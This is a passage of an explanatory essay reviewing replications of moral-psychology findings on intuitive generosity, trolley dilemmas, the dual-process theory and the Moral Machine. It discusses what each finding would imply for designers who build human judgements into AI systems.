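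People who decided quickly gave more, whether they had been told to hurry or to wait. The original analysis compares the 69% in the top row with the 61% in the bottom row. The 61% includes naturally quick people who waited as instructed, while slow people who missed the deadline are excluded altogether. In the Association for Psychological Science's announcement, *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, the replicators call this selection effect the "most straightforward interpretation" of their results.

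The table does not prove that interpretation, because fast deciders should also give more under either instruction if deciding fast makes people generous. Supporting the theory requires evidence that making people decide faster makes them give more, and the comparison between the complete groups did not provide it.

Monin and Miller's hiring experiment has a milder form of the same problem. Its effect rises from 0.44 to 0.59 when the analysis excludes students who did not choose the star applicant. Students made that choice after random assignment, and in the replication, 75% of the control group chose the star, compared with 86% of those for whom the star was a woman. Excluding people for something fixed before assignment, such as their age, does not create this problem.

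### Rand's reply

Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, pointed out that the original result did replicate when analysed in the original way. He accepted that the data were ambiguous about whether time pressure had caused the difference, but argued that including everyone makes a real effect look smaller, because most of the hurried group never actually hurried. If the limit had no effect on those who missed it, the average for the whole group would be only about 34% of the effect on those who complied. Dividing the top of the confidence interval by that share gives the largest effect compatible with the data:

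1.86 ÷ 0.341 ≈ 5.5 percentage points

This correction is fair, so the replication does not rule out a modest effect. But 5.5 points is about a third of the original study's 15.3.

Rand also suggested that the time limit may have made the late participants less generous, hiding an increase among the others. The replication had added an on-screen timer at his suggestion, and people who watched it reach zero may have felt annoyed or decided that their choice no longer counted. This could explain why they gave 56%, less than those who had waited as instructed, but so could selection, if less generous people were more likely to miss the limit. Rand acknowledged that he had thought of the timer explanation only after seeing the results.

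He used two tests to argue against selection, both also designed after the results were known. First, he adjusted for traits the laboratories had measured, such as trust and experience with similar games, and the difference among compliant participants did not shrink. Selection on an unmeasured trait could still explain the difference. Second, he compared laboratories. If exclusion reveals a real effect that non-compliance had diluted, laboratories with a larger difference among all participants should also show a larger increase after exclusion. They did (r = 0.36), but the relation was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

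His broader defence rests on his own 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies with 15,850 participants. In games like this one, encouraging intuition by methods other than time pressure increased cooperation even with everyone included, and he found no sign of publication bias. For time pressure, the difference was a significant 4.3 points after exclusions but a non-significant 1.3 points with everyone included. As of 2026, the claim that intuition favours cooperation therefore remains open, but the experiments with a time limit are poor evidence for it.

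### What would follow for a designer

All three claims are easy to state as facts about human nature. Bushwick wrote in *Human First Impulse Is Generosity* in 2012 that the speed result "indicates that generosity is innate". In an interview for National Geographic's *Quick intuitive decisions foster more charity and cooperation than slow calculated ones*, Rand more cautiously suspected that emotional appeals might win more cooperation than rational ones. A designer who took any of these claims as settled could build it into an AI system where it would be hard to notice later. The following examples are invented.

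A designer who believes in licensing might build a hiring assistant that learns from managers' stated preferences and corrects for the effect. Whenever a manager has just chosen a woman, the system would assume that his next preference is tilted towards men by 0.44 standard deviations and subtract that amount to remove the bias. But in the replication's cement company case, people moved 0.38 standard deviations in the other direction. If managers did the same, the correction would increase the distortion from 0.38 to 0.82.

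With free will, designers are likely to err by being too cautious. A designer who feared that doubting free will leads people to cheat might train a chatbot to avoid the arguments against it, or to present them as weaker than they are. Users would then get less honest answers to a serious philosophical question, though 145 experiments have not established that protecting their belief in free will reduces cheating. The designer would have better reason to worry about the chatbot's influence on the belief itself, since a single text can shift it a little.

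The speed claim could affect how a developer collects human judgements. Suppose she wants a system to learn people's cooperative instincts, so she asks them how they would divide money, gives them 10 seconds and discards late answers. If they behaved like the participants in the replication, discarding those answers would raise the average contribution in her data from 61% to 69% without anyone having become more generous. It would also exclude about two thirds of the people she asked, so the system would learn the preferences of those who decide fast.

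## Trolley dilemmas: which findings hold and which do not

Most of the failed findings so far were context-based effects. Trolley dilemmas allow a fairer comparison with content-based effects because researchers have used the same few stories to study both. Changing the story has produced effects that recur in large samples around the world, while the effects of distracting readers or prompting them to reflect have mostly shrunk towards zero. A well-known argument in moral philosophy draws on both kinds of effect.

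### The cases

In the switch case, which goes back to a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. Someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the footbridge case, from a 1976 article by Judith Jarvis Thomson, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man.

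Psychologists call the answer that saves the most lives "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. They call the refusal to sacrifice someone "deontological", after theories based on rights and duties. These labels describe people's answers, not their reasons, and many people who reject utilitarianism would still pull the lever.

Researchers have concentrated on two differences between the cases. The first is that the harm in the footbridge case is a means, because the plan works only if the trolley hits the man. In the switch case the harm is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. According to the doctrine of double effect, harm that would be wrong as a means can be permissible as a side effect of doing good. The second difference is personal force, the psychologist Joshua Greene and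 his colleagues' term for harm that someone inflicts with the force of her own muscles. Pushing a man with a pole takes personal force even though nobody touches him, but opening a trapdoor under him with a switch does not.

The two features can vary separately, which gives four cases:

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a side effect | Switch: the trolley goes onto a side track and hits a workman there | Collision: someone running across a footbridge to reach a switch knocks a workman off it |
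| Harm as a means | Loop: the side track leads back to the five, and a workman's body stops the trolley | Footbridge: someone pushes a man into the trolley's path |

### A large difference that came back smaller

In 2007, Marc Hauser and his colleagues reported that 89% of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley, while 11% thought it permissible to push the man (d = 2.50). When Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison in Many Labs 2 with 6,842 participants, the figures were 71% and 17% (d = 1.35, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.41). The effect size fell by almost half, though the gap in percentage points fell less, from 78 to 54. The effect is still one of the largest in this field.

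Hauser's team had suggested that the effect might be weaker among people who already knew the trolley problem. It was slightly weaker, at 1.20 among those who said they had met such a task before and 1.47 among those who said they had not.

Many Labs 2 presents this result as support for the doctrine of double effect, but the switch and footbridge cases also differ in personal force, so we can't tell from the 54-point gap which feature matters. A second pair of cases from Hauser's study separates the two features better. Ned and Oscar can each divert the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five people. Ned's loop has a man on it who is heavy enough to stop the trolley. Oscar's loop has a heavy object that will stop it, with a man standing in front of the object. The man dies in both stories and nobody pushes him, but only Ned needs the man's body to stop the trolley.

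In the original study, 72% of people thought Oscar's act, which kills a man as a side effect, was permissible, and 56% thought the same of Ned's, which kills a man as a means (d = 0.34). Klein and colleagues found 64% and 53% among 7,923 people (d = 0.25). The distinction between means and side effects therefore influences people's judgments when personal force is absent, but the difference in the replication was only 11 percentage points. Something else must account for most of the gap between the switch and footbridge dilemmas.

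### Personal force in 45 countries

Greene and his colleagues proposed in 2009 that the missing factor was personal force. They also reported an interaction, in which using someone as a means lowered people's ratings much more when doing so took personal force.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments in 45 countries for the registered report *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. Participants rated how acceptable the sacrifice was, from 1 to 9. The team grouped the countries into the Eastern, Southern and Western clusters used in the Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars. They isolated personal force by comparing the trapdoor version of the footbridge case with the version in which someone pushes the man with a pole, and harm as a means by comparing the switch case with the trapdoor version.

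The interaction is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (footbridge − collision) − (loop − switch)

Suppose the loop case scores 1 point below the switch case, and the footbridge case scores 2.2 points below the collision case. The interaction is then −1.2, because using someone as a means lowers the score by 1.2 points more when it requires personal force.

The table gives the results for the trolley stories. A positive d means the feature made the sacrifice less acceptable. The first figure in each cell comes from the main analysis, and the second also includes people who already knew such dilemmas.

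| Cluster | Personal force (d) | Harm as a means (d) | Interaction (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eastern | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.11 / −0.85 |
| Southern | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.61 | −1.00 / −1.39 |
| Western | 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.64 | −1.23 / −1.17 |

Personal force affected ratings in every cluster, whether or not the analysis included people who already knew the dilemmas. It also affected them when the team replaced the trolley with a speedboat and drowning swimmers. Physical contact made no detectable difference, so people seem to judge pushing someone with a pole to be about as bad as pushing them by hand. A smaller replication by Lynds and Mackinnon in 2024 also found that personal force lowered ratings, although FORRT's *Pushing moral buttons* codes that replication's overall outcome as mixed.

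The interaction was clear only in the Western cluster. Bago and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if an effect exists with how probable they are if it does not. They required a factor above 10 to claim an effect and below 0.1 to claim its absence. For the trolley stories, the factor was over 100 billion in the West, 9.4 in the South and 0.6 in the East. A factor of 0.6 is inconclusive. The team wanted 1,800 people in each cluster for this test but got 323 in the East and 690 in the South, so the Eastern result reflects a lack of data more than a difference between cultures.

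### When four fifths of the sample drops out

The main analysis excluded 80.6% of the 27,502 people who completed the survey. More than half of all participants already knew such dilemmas, and others failed attention checks, found the material confusing or were not native speakers. Some of these exclusions depended on what people did after random assignment, as with the time limit in Rand's experiment on generosity. For one attention check, people had to identify the physical action described in the story, which may have been harder for some stories than for others.

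Bago and colleagues reran the analysis without excluding any participants. The evidence for effects of personal force and harm as a means remained strong in all three clusters, so the exclusions did not create those effects. The effect of harm as a means shrank to 0.17 in the East, 0.40 in the South and 0.34 in the West, as expected if careless answers dilute a real difference. In the trolley stories, the interaction between the two factors now also appeared in the East. In the speedboat stories, it was clear only in the West, with or without the exclusions.

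They had also predicted that both features would matter more in collectivist cultures, where people report stronger feelings of shame and guilt, but the planned tests were inconclusive. The team calls the effect of personal force universal, but their participants were mostly young (26 on average), educated and online, and none came from small hunter-gatherer societies.

Edmond Awad and his colleagues published an even larger dataset in 2020. Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?* reports that it covers 42 countries, ten languages and three scenarios (switch, loop and footbridge), in each of which one worker can die to save five. In every country, people accepted the sacrifice most readily in the switch case and least readily in the footbridge case, with the loop in between. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries,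 so a designer could rely on the ranking almost anywhere but should not assume that one country's acceptance rates apply in another.

### The dual-process theory

Greene explains the ranking with the dual-process theory of moral judgement. He and his colleagues proposed it in 2001, after brain scans suggested that cases like the footbridge engage emotional processes more than cases like the switch. The theory distinguishes quick, effortless and unconscious processing, which tends to produce deontological answers, from slow, effortful and conscious processing, which tends to produce utilitarian ones. On this account, people rarely override their strong automatic response to the thought of pushing a man, but they count the lives when considering the lever because the thought of pulling it triggers a weak response or none.

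If this is right, keeping people's minds busy should interfere with utilitarian answers. In a 2008 experiment, Greene and his colleagues gave participants an extra mental task while they judged dilemmas. This cognitive load slowed utilitarian answers but not deontological ones. It did not make utilitarian answers less common, so only the response times supported the theory.

Response times are hard to interpret because people take longer to give any answer that is unusual for them or for the case. If most people reject pushing, the few who accept it will be slower for that reason alone. In 2017, Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay reanalysed 26 datasets to account for this. They estimated the point at which a given person was equally likely to give either answer to a given dilemma, so that rarity couldn't explain a delay. At that point, the two kinds of answer took equally long.

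A more direct test is whether distraction and haste change what people decide. Rehren (2024), *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies gave people a second task, tired them out beforehand, told them to think carefully or trust their gut, or limited their time. A positive effect means that more deliberation went with more utilitarian answers, as the theory predicts. The pooled effect was g = 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), narrowly missing significance. A study would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to detect an effect of that size with a power of 0.8, but the studies averaged 195 people in total.

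Even 0.06 may be too high, because small studies that contradicted the theory were largely missing from the published literature. One correction for this lowered the estimate to −0.02, and another, which tends to overcorrect, lowered it to −0.11. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself.

Defenders of the theory could say that the techniques failed to change how people were thinking. Studies that checked for such a change and reported one showed a small significant effect (g = 0.11), but it did not differ significantly from the effect in the other studies. Rehren adds that if the techniques do not work, the studies are uninformative, so even the successful ones cannot support the theory. Greene has also said that the theory should be tested on harder cases, in which the sacrifice involves direct bodily harm and people disagree about what to do. When the analysis was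 restricted to those cases, the effect was 0.05 and not significant.

### Separating two motives

A further objection is that a trolley dilemma offers only two options, so it cannot tell whether someone who refuses to push cares little about the five or cares a great deal about not killing. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski addressed this in 2013 by adding dilemmas in which the harm does more damage than it prevents. Both motives then favour refusing. Comparing the two sets gives separate scores for concern about outcomes (U) and for rejection of harm (D):

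U = share of harms refused when harm does more damage than it prevents − share refused when it does more good

D = share refused when harm does more good ÷ (1 − U)

In a made-up example, Anna refuses to cause 90% of the harms that do more damage than good and 60% of those that do more good than damage. Her U, which measures concern for outcomes, is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and her D, which measures aversion to harm, is 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.86. Ben refuses 70% and 40%, so his U is also 0.30 but his D is about 0.57. Ben would look more utilitarian than Anna in ordinary trolley dilemmas because he minds causing harm less, although they care equally about outcomes.

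Twelve studies in Rehren's meta-analysis, with 2,577 participants, used this method. Deliberation raised U by 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.23), again in the predicted direction but not significant. This result is compatible with a small effect, but not with the division of labour between two systems that the theory describes.

The data from 45 countries also raise doubts about what a "utilitarian" answer measures. Bago and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes. Accepting the sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with a general willingness to harm some people for the greater good, but at only 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial concern for everyone's welfare. If a developer wanted an AI system to care about all people equally and selected training answers from people who would push the man, the developer would mostly be selecting for tolerance of harm.

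These results count against the claim that utilitarian judgement takes more effort. They are less informative about the role of emotion, which is a separate part of Greene's view. In a 2007 study, patients with damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in emotion gave more utilitarian answers than other people. The study did not rely on distracting participants, but it included only a handful of these patients.

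### Does reflection make people more utilitarian?

Joseph Paxton, Greene and a third colleague tried to encourage deliberation instead of blocking it. In their 2012 experiment, half the participants did three puzzles before judging three moral dilemmas, and half did them afterwards. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The correct answer is five cents, but ten comes to mind first. One of the dilemmas was the footbridge case. In the other two, a captain can save his crew by shooting a dying sailor, and a mother must smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. Participants who did the puzzles first found the sacrifices more acceptable (d = 0.43).

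Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, repeated the experiment as a student project at Stanford and summarised earlier attempts. Attie and Knobe had failed to reproduce the effect in 2017, as had Fereday, another student, in 2019. Pereira suspected that online participants already knew the puzzles, so he replaced most of the puzzles with less familiar ones, but the effect still did not appear. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample sizes and the second d follow from the reported statistics.

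| Experiment | Participants | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first | d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paxton and colleagues, 2012 | 92 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | 298 | 3.19 | 2.99 | 0.13 |
| Fereday, 2019 | 84 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 |
| Pereira, 2024 | 160 | 2.74 | 2.96 | −0.18 |

The average effect across the three replications, weighted by sample size, is almost exactly zero, with an interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.18 that excludes the original effect. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* also records two failed replications, one from the X-Phi Replicability Project and one from a collection of student replications, though these may overlap with the experiments in the table.

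The one success came in 2014, when Paxton and Greene's group reported the effect again with a different dilemma, but the statistics that Pereira quotes imply a comparison of only 17 people. Pereira's own data show how easily samples of this size can mislead. The plan excluded anyone who failed an attention check or got every puzzle wrong. With all 241 participants included, the difference reversed, and the puzzles-first group gave slightly higher ratings (2.83 against 2.68). The difference was not significant with or without these exclusions.

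Among people who did the puzzles first, those who solved more of them also gave more utilitarian answers, both in the original study (r = 0.39) and in Pereira's replication (r = 0.24). This may mean that reflective people judge differently, but it doesn't show that making someone reflect will change their mind. A survey designer would need evidence of that before expecting a "think carefully" step to produce more utilitarian answers.

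### The debunking argument

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer used the trolley findings to argue that people should put less trust in the intuition against pushing the man, and in deontological theories that rest on intuitions like it. Singer made the argument in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) and Greene in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). Their versions differ in emphasis, but the argument needs most of the following premises.

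| Premise | Kind of claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People object more to pushing the man than to diverting the trolley | Empirical | Strong, and replicated in many countries |
| Personal force is one of the causes | Empirical | Strong, and replicated in all three clusters |
| The objection comes from an automatic emotional response, while approval comes from effortful reasoning | Empirical | Weak on effort, unsettled on emotion |
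| Evolution shaped that response when people could harm each other only at close range | Empirical | Plausible, but trolley experiments do not test it |
| Whether a killing takes personal force makes no moral difference | Moral | No experiment could establish it |
| A judgement that depends on a morally irrelevant feature deserves less trust | Philosophical | Widely accepted, but not an empirical finding |
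| The judgement that five lives outweigh one has no similar defect | Partly moral | Disputed |

Singer thought it obvious that the method of killing was irrelevant. He argued that killing someone in a way that became possible only recently should be no better than killing them in a way that was possible a million years ago. He also thought the preference for saving five over one looked more like a product of reason than of evolved emotion. Critics answer that the belief that every death counts equally must also have causes, and that nobody has shown those causes to be more trustworthy.

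Selim Berker made the most influential objection in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He argued that the scientific findings do not help justify the moral conclusions drawn from them. Finding that one judgement is emotional and another is reasoned does not discredit the emotional one unless emotion is a bad guide to morality, and an evolutionary origin would threaten utilitarian intuitions as much as deontological ones. Berker thought that the best version of the argument relies on the claim that deontological judgements respond to morally irrelevant features. But he argued that philosophers have to decide which features are irrelevant without the help of experiments, and that the argument then no longer needs the brain scans. He also denied that the contrast between personal and impersonal harm matches the contrast between deontological and utilitarian judgement.

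In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene accepted that science alone cannot yield a moral conclusion, but replied that it can when combined with a moral assumption that hardly anyone disputes. If researchers found that a defendant's race influenced juries, people would conclude that those juries were judging badly. That conclusion relies on the ethical assumption that race is irrelevant, but only research can reveal that race is having an effect. Similarly, nobody knew from introspection that personal force was influencing their view of the footbridge case.

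His second argument does not depend on any particular feature. He argued that automatic responses work well only where genes, culture or personal experience have shaped them by trial and error, much as a camera's automatic settings suit the scenes its makers had in mind. For unfamiliar problems, he thought people should reason things out, as a photographer would switch to manual settings.

The argument from irrelevant features depends only on the finding that personal force changes judgements, which is the best-replicated finding here, and not on the claim that utilitarian answers take effort. Berker's complaint that the evidence about processing played no role in the argument therefore partly helps Greene, because the argument can survive if that evidence fails. The replication record is a bigger problem for the camera argument, which assumes that slow reasoning makes people more likely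 to weigh consequences. Rehren's pooled effect provides little evidence that it does.

### How much would the argument remove?

Effect size is also a problem for the argument from irrelevant features, as it was for the claim about emotion and moral responsibility. In Bago and colleagues' Western cluster, ratings fell by 1.46 points between the switch case and the trapdoor, which involves no personal force, and by another 0.59 points between the trapdoor and the pole. By a rough calculation, personal force therefore accounts for about 29% of the total drop in the West, compared with 43% in the South and 46% in the East. Someone who accepted every premise of the argument would still have to explain why people dislike dropping a man through a trapdoor, whereas a defender of double effect can say that it uses him as a means.

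This calculation is approximate because the switch and trapdoor cases came from separate rounds of data collection and differ in more than one respect. The Ned and Oscar stories suggest that, without force, using someone as a means has a much smaller effect. That result and the interaction in the Western data would both support Greene, because they suggest that people care about the difference between means and side effects mainly when they imagine killing with their own hands. As of 2026, how much of the footbridge intuition personal force explains depends heavily on which pair of stories one compares.

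The finding creates a problem for AI whether or not force matters morally. A software system almost never uses muscular force, so if it learned from human answers that remote harm is more acceptable than hands-on harm, it would apply the more permissive standard to nearly everything it did. A designer who agrees with Greene that force is irrelevant still has to choose whether to make the system stricter about flipping switches or more lenient about pushing people, and the experiments do not show which is right.

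### From answers to actions

All these experiments ask what people think of an imaginary case. In 2018, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets tested whether people's answers match what they do. One group of participants saw a cage with five mice and another with one. The researchers told them that the five mice would soon receive a painful electric shock unless the participant pressed a button, which would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know that. Another group only read about the situation and said what they would do.

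About 34% of those who imagined the choice said they would leave the button alone, but only about 16% of those who faced it did. Participants' answers to a set of standard hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press the button, though they did predict some of what people felt and thought about the decision.

The study drew several published criticisms in 2019. Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt argued that the data were too weak to show that hypothetical preferences predict real choices worse than they predict imagined ones. As with the null results in the Pipeline Project, a weak relation could easily have gone undetected, especially since more than 80% of people made the same choice. Shocking a mouse is also very different from killing a man, so even a conclusive result would not show who would push someone off a bridge.

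Dillon Plunkett and Greene objected that the study misunderstood the purpose of trolley dilemmas. In their view, researchers use the dilemmas to learn how people think, much as vision scientists use optical illusions, and not to predict behaviour. They also pointed to studies in which dilemma answers correlated with real-world differences. Their defence is reasonable for psychology, but it offers little to a developer who collects dilemma answers as a record of human values. If she had used the imagined version of the mouse experiment, she would have recorded twice as many refusals as the real one produced. Even with more accurate data, she would still have to decide whether the system should copy what people say or what they do.

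## The Moral Machine: survey answers as rules for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars gave trolley dilemmas a practical use, because engineers might have to decide in advance whom a car should hit if its brakes fail. In June 2016, a team based largely at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could say what such a car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories.

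The website used preference elicitation, which means asking people to choose between options to infer how they weigh each option's features. In each session, visitors saw drawings of 13 accidents. In each one, the car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The groups had one to five members from a set of 20 characters, such as a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person and a dog.

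Twelve of the accidents tested six features of the victims (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two accidents for each feature. The remaining accident was completely random. The software also varied three features of the situation at random: which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

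### From paired choices to an average effect

Awad and colleagues measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, this difference is the probability that visitors spare a younger group minus the probability that they spare an older one, averaged over all the other features. The invented counts below show the calculation for 2,000 accidents in which a younger group faces an older one.

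| Who survives if the car stays on course | Accidents | Young spared | Old spared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The young | 1,000 | 775 | 225 |
| The old | 1,000 | 715 | 285 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,490 | 510 |

effect of age = 1,490/2,000 − 510/2,000 = 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49

effect of staying on course = (775 + 285)/2,000 − (225 + 715)/2,000 = 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06

Both results match the published effects. The same choices can be used to measure both because swerving spares the young as often as staying on course does, so a dislike of swerving cannot be mistaken for a preference about age.

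An effect of 0.49 is not enough to tell how many people want cars to favour the young. Everyone might spare the young about three times in four. Or 49% of people might always spare the young, while the other 51% ignore age and choose on other grounds, so they spare the young half the time. Both populations would spare the young in 74.5% of accidents, but in the second, most people don't think age should count.

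The size of an effect also depends on which pairs the designers include. The main data always set younger people against older ones, never children against children. In an accident between two similar groups, each survives half the time, whatever people think about age. If such accidents made up half the data, the probability of sparing the young would fall from 0.745 to 0.6225 and the effect from 0.49 to 0.245. Awad and colleagues expected the effects of species, gender, fitness and status to halve too, while the effect of number would stay the same. They left these accidents out of the main results because including them would make the comparison between features unfair. The ranking of preferences therefore partly reflects the design of the survey.

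### What visitors preferred

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people, people of higher status and people who were crossing legally. Their preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their preferences. Bago and colleagues later used the same clusters for trolley dilemmas. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some former French territories. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. The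 Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. Respondents from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

### What a huge sample does not fix

The main analysis covers about 35 million decisions, so it has almost no chance error. The standard error of the age effect is 0.0008, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.488 to 0.492. We would learn very little from a direct replication with another few million visitors to the same website, because it would almost certainly give the same answer.

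One reason is self-selection. People visited the website because they had heard about it and were curious. Most of those who filled in its optional survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population on gender, age, income and education. The preferences kept their direction and order, except for the weak one between passengers and pedestrians. This suggests that imbalances in those four traits did not distort the American results much, but reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as an interest in online games about life-and-death choices.

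The national results also have much smaller samples than the headline suggests. The smallest sample among the countries in the clusters was 101 respondents. If each completed one session, they made about 200 choices about age, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.12, not counting any bias from who chose to take part.

The format of the question may matter even more. The website described each victim and outcome with complete certainty, which no real car could do, and visitors had to choose which of two groups would die. Researchers have to change this format to find out whether the answers depend on it.

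### When people can refuse to choose by age or gender

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the Moral Machine could not detect a preference for equality because it gave people no way to express one. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, using samples that roughly matched each country's population. They asked about one feature at a time, in words instead of pictures. Half the participants had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally.

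In the two-option group, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7% chose to save women. In the other group, which could decline to favor either sex, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally. The study therefore conceptually replicated the Moral Machine's result, but it also provided strong evidence against interpreting that result to mean that people want cars to favor women.

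The gap is too large to have come from Bigman and Gray's exclusion of 647 people for failing attention checks, some of which came after random assignment. Even if all 647 had been in the group with the third option and had rejected it, 64% of that group would still have wanted equal treatment for men and women.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. One made decisions using only features of the situation, such as the number of people it could save, and the other also used age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. Bigman and Gray also imagined a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The combined answers might show racial bias, but they would not justify concluding that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

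### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accepted that how people are asked can affect the results, but defended their own method. They argued that visitors who thought age should not count could have ignored it and chosen by other features, and that age would have ranked at the bottom if millions had done so.

Bigman and Gray's data suggest that people who want a feature ignored don't pick at random when forced to choose. If everyone who wanted gender ignored had done so, about half of the two-option group would have saved women, not 87.7%. People who think a feature should not count may still lean slightly towards one side, which is enough to decide a forced choice. Moral Machine visitors had other features to go by, so the problem may be smaller there.

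Awad and colleagues also objected that the third option, "treat equally", sounded entirely pleasant, while the other two mentioned killing. They pointed out that it could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The share choosing it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although this study also drew its participants from a different online panel. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

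Their best evidence came from unpublished Moral Machine data. After the 13 accidents, visitors could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equal treatment was the most common answer for gender and fitness but not for age, where answers leaned clearly towards the young. The two methods conflicted only on status. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but most often chose equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues concluded that people might be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their choices.

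The slider results count against the idea that the forced choice alone created the age preference. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices. Someone who had just spared several children would have had to drag the age slider back to the middle to express a belief in equality. The status result shows that many people were willing to move a slider that far, but the starting position may still have influenced other people's answers.

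### What "equal" asks the car to do

Suppose a self-driving car will hit a woman if it stays on course and a man if it swerves. It could ignore gender by always staying on course, which leaves the woman no chance of survival, or by choosing at random, which gives each person an even chance. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the term "equality" hides this difference. They prefer "impartiality", which only rules out certain reasons for a decision, and say the car needs a further rule to determine what it does.

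They gave 102 people dilemmas about age, gender and status. The third option was always a specific impartial rule. Participants chose it 76% of the time when the rule was to do nothing, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim. The table compares these results with Bigman and Gray's.

| Wording of the third option | Ignore gender | Ignore age |
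|---|---:|---:|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Do nothing, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The answers about gender hardly depend on the wording, so a designer can be fairly confident that people in these countries do not want cars to choose by gender. The majority view on age, however, reverses between the studies. Paulo and colleagues' sample was small, but its margin of error was about 10 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 61% to 41%. Other differences between the studies might explain it, because the wording of the option was not the only thing that changed. Despite millions of recorded choices, we don't know as of 2026 whether most people want a car to spare a child over an elderly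 person.

Answers also depend on whose perspective people take. Moral Machine visitors judged as onlookers. In the first experiment of *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who took the pedestrian's perspective were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least. Everyone became more willing as the number of pedestrians grew, but people who imagined themselves as the passenger never lost their reluctance entirely. A manufacturer that surveyed its customers and a city that surveyed its pedestrians could therefore collect different "public preferences" from the same population.

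### A proposal to let the answers vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed using the Moral Machine data to make the car's decisions. Philosophers have not agreed on the correct ethical principles, so they suggested letting society's preferences stand in for them. Their system has four steps:

1. Ask many people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
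2. Use each person's choices to estimate how much weight he or she gives to each feature.
3. Combine these individual models into one model of the whole group.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the group model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule.

The system is based on 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. That is an average of 14 choices each, fewer than the "few dozen" suggested in the paper. The car would use the vote only when it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

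In the version they built, each outcome gets a score by multiplying its features by the voter's weights and adding up the results. The model then predicts the voter's choices:

probability of choosing A over B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

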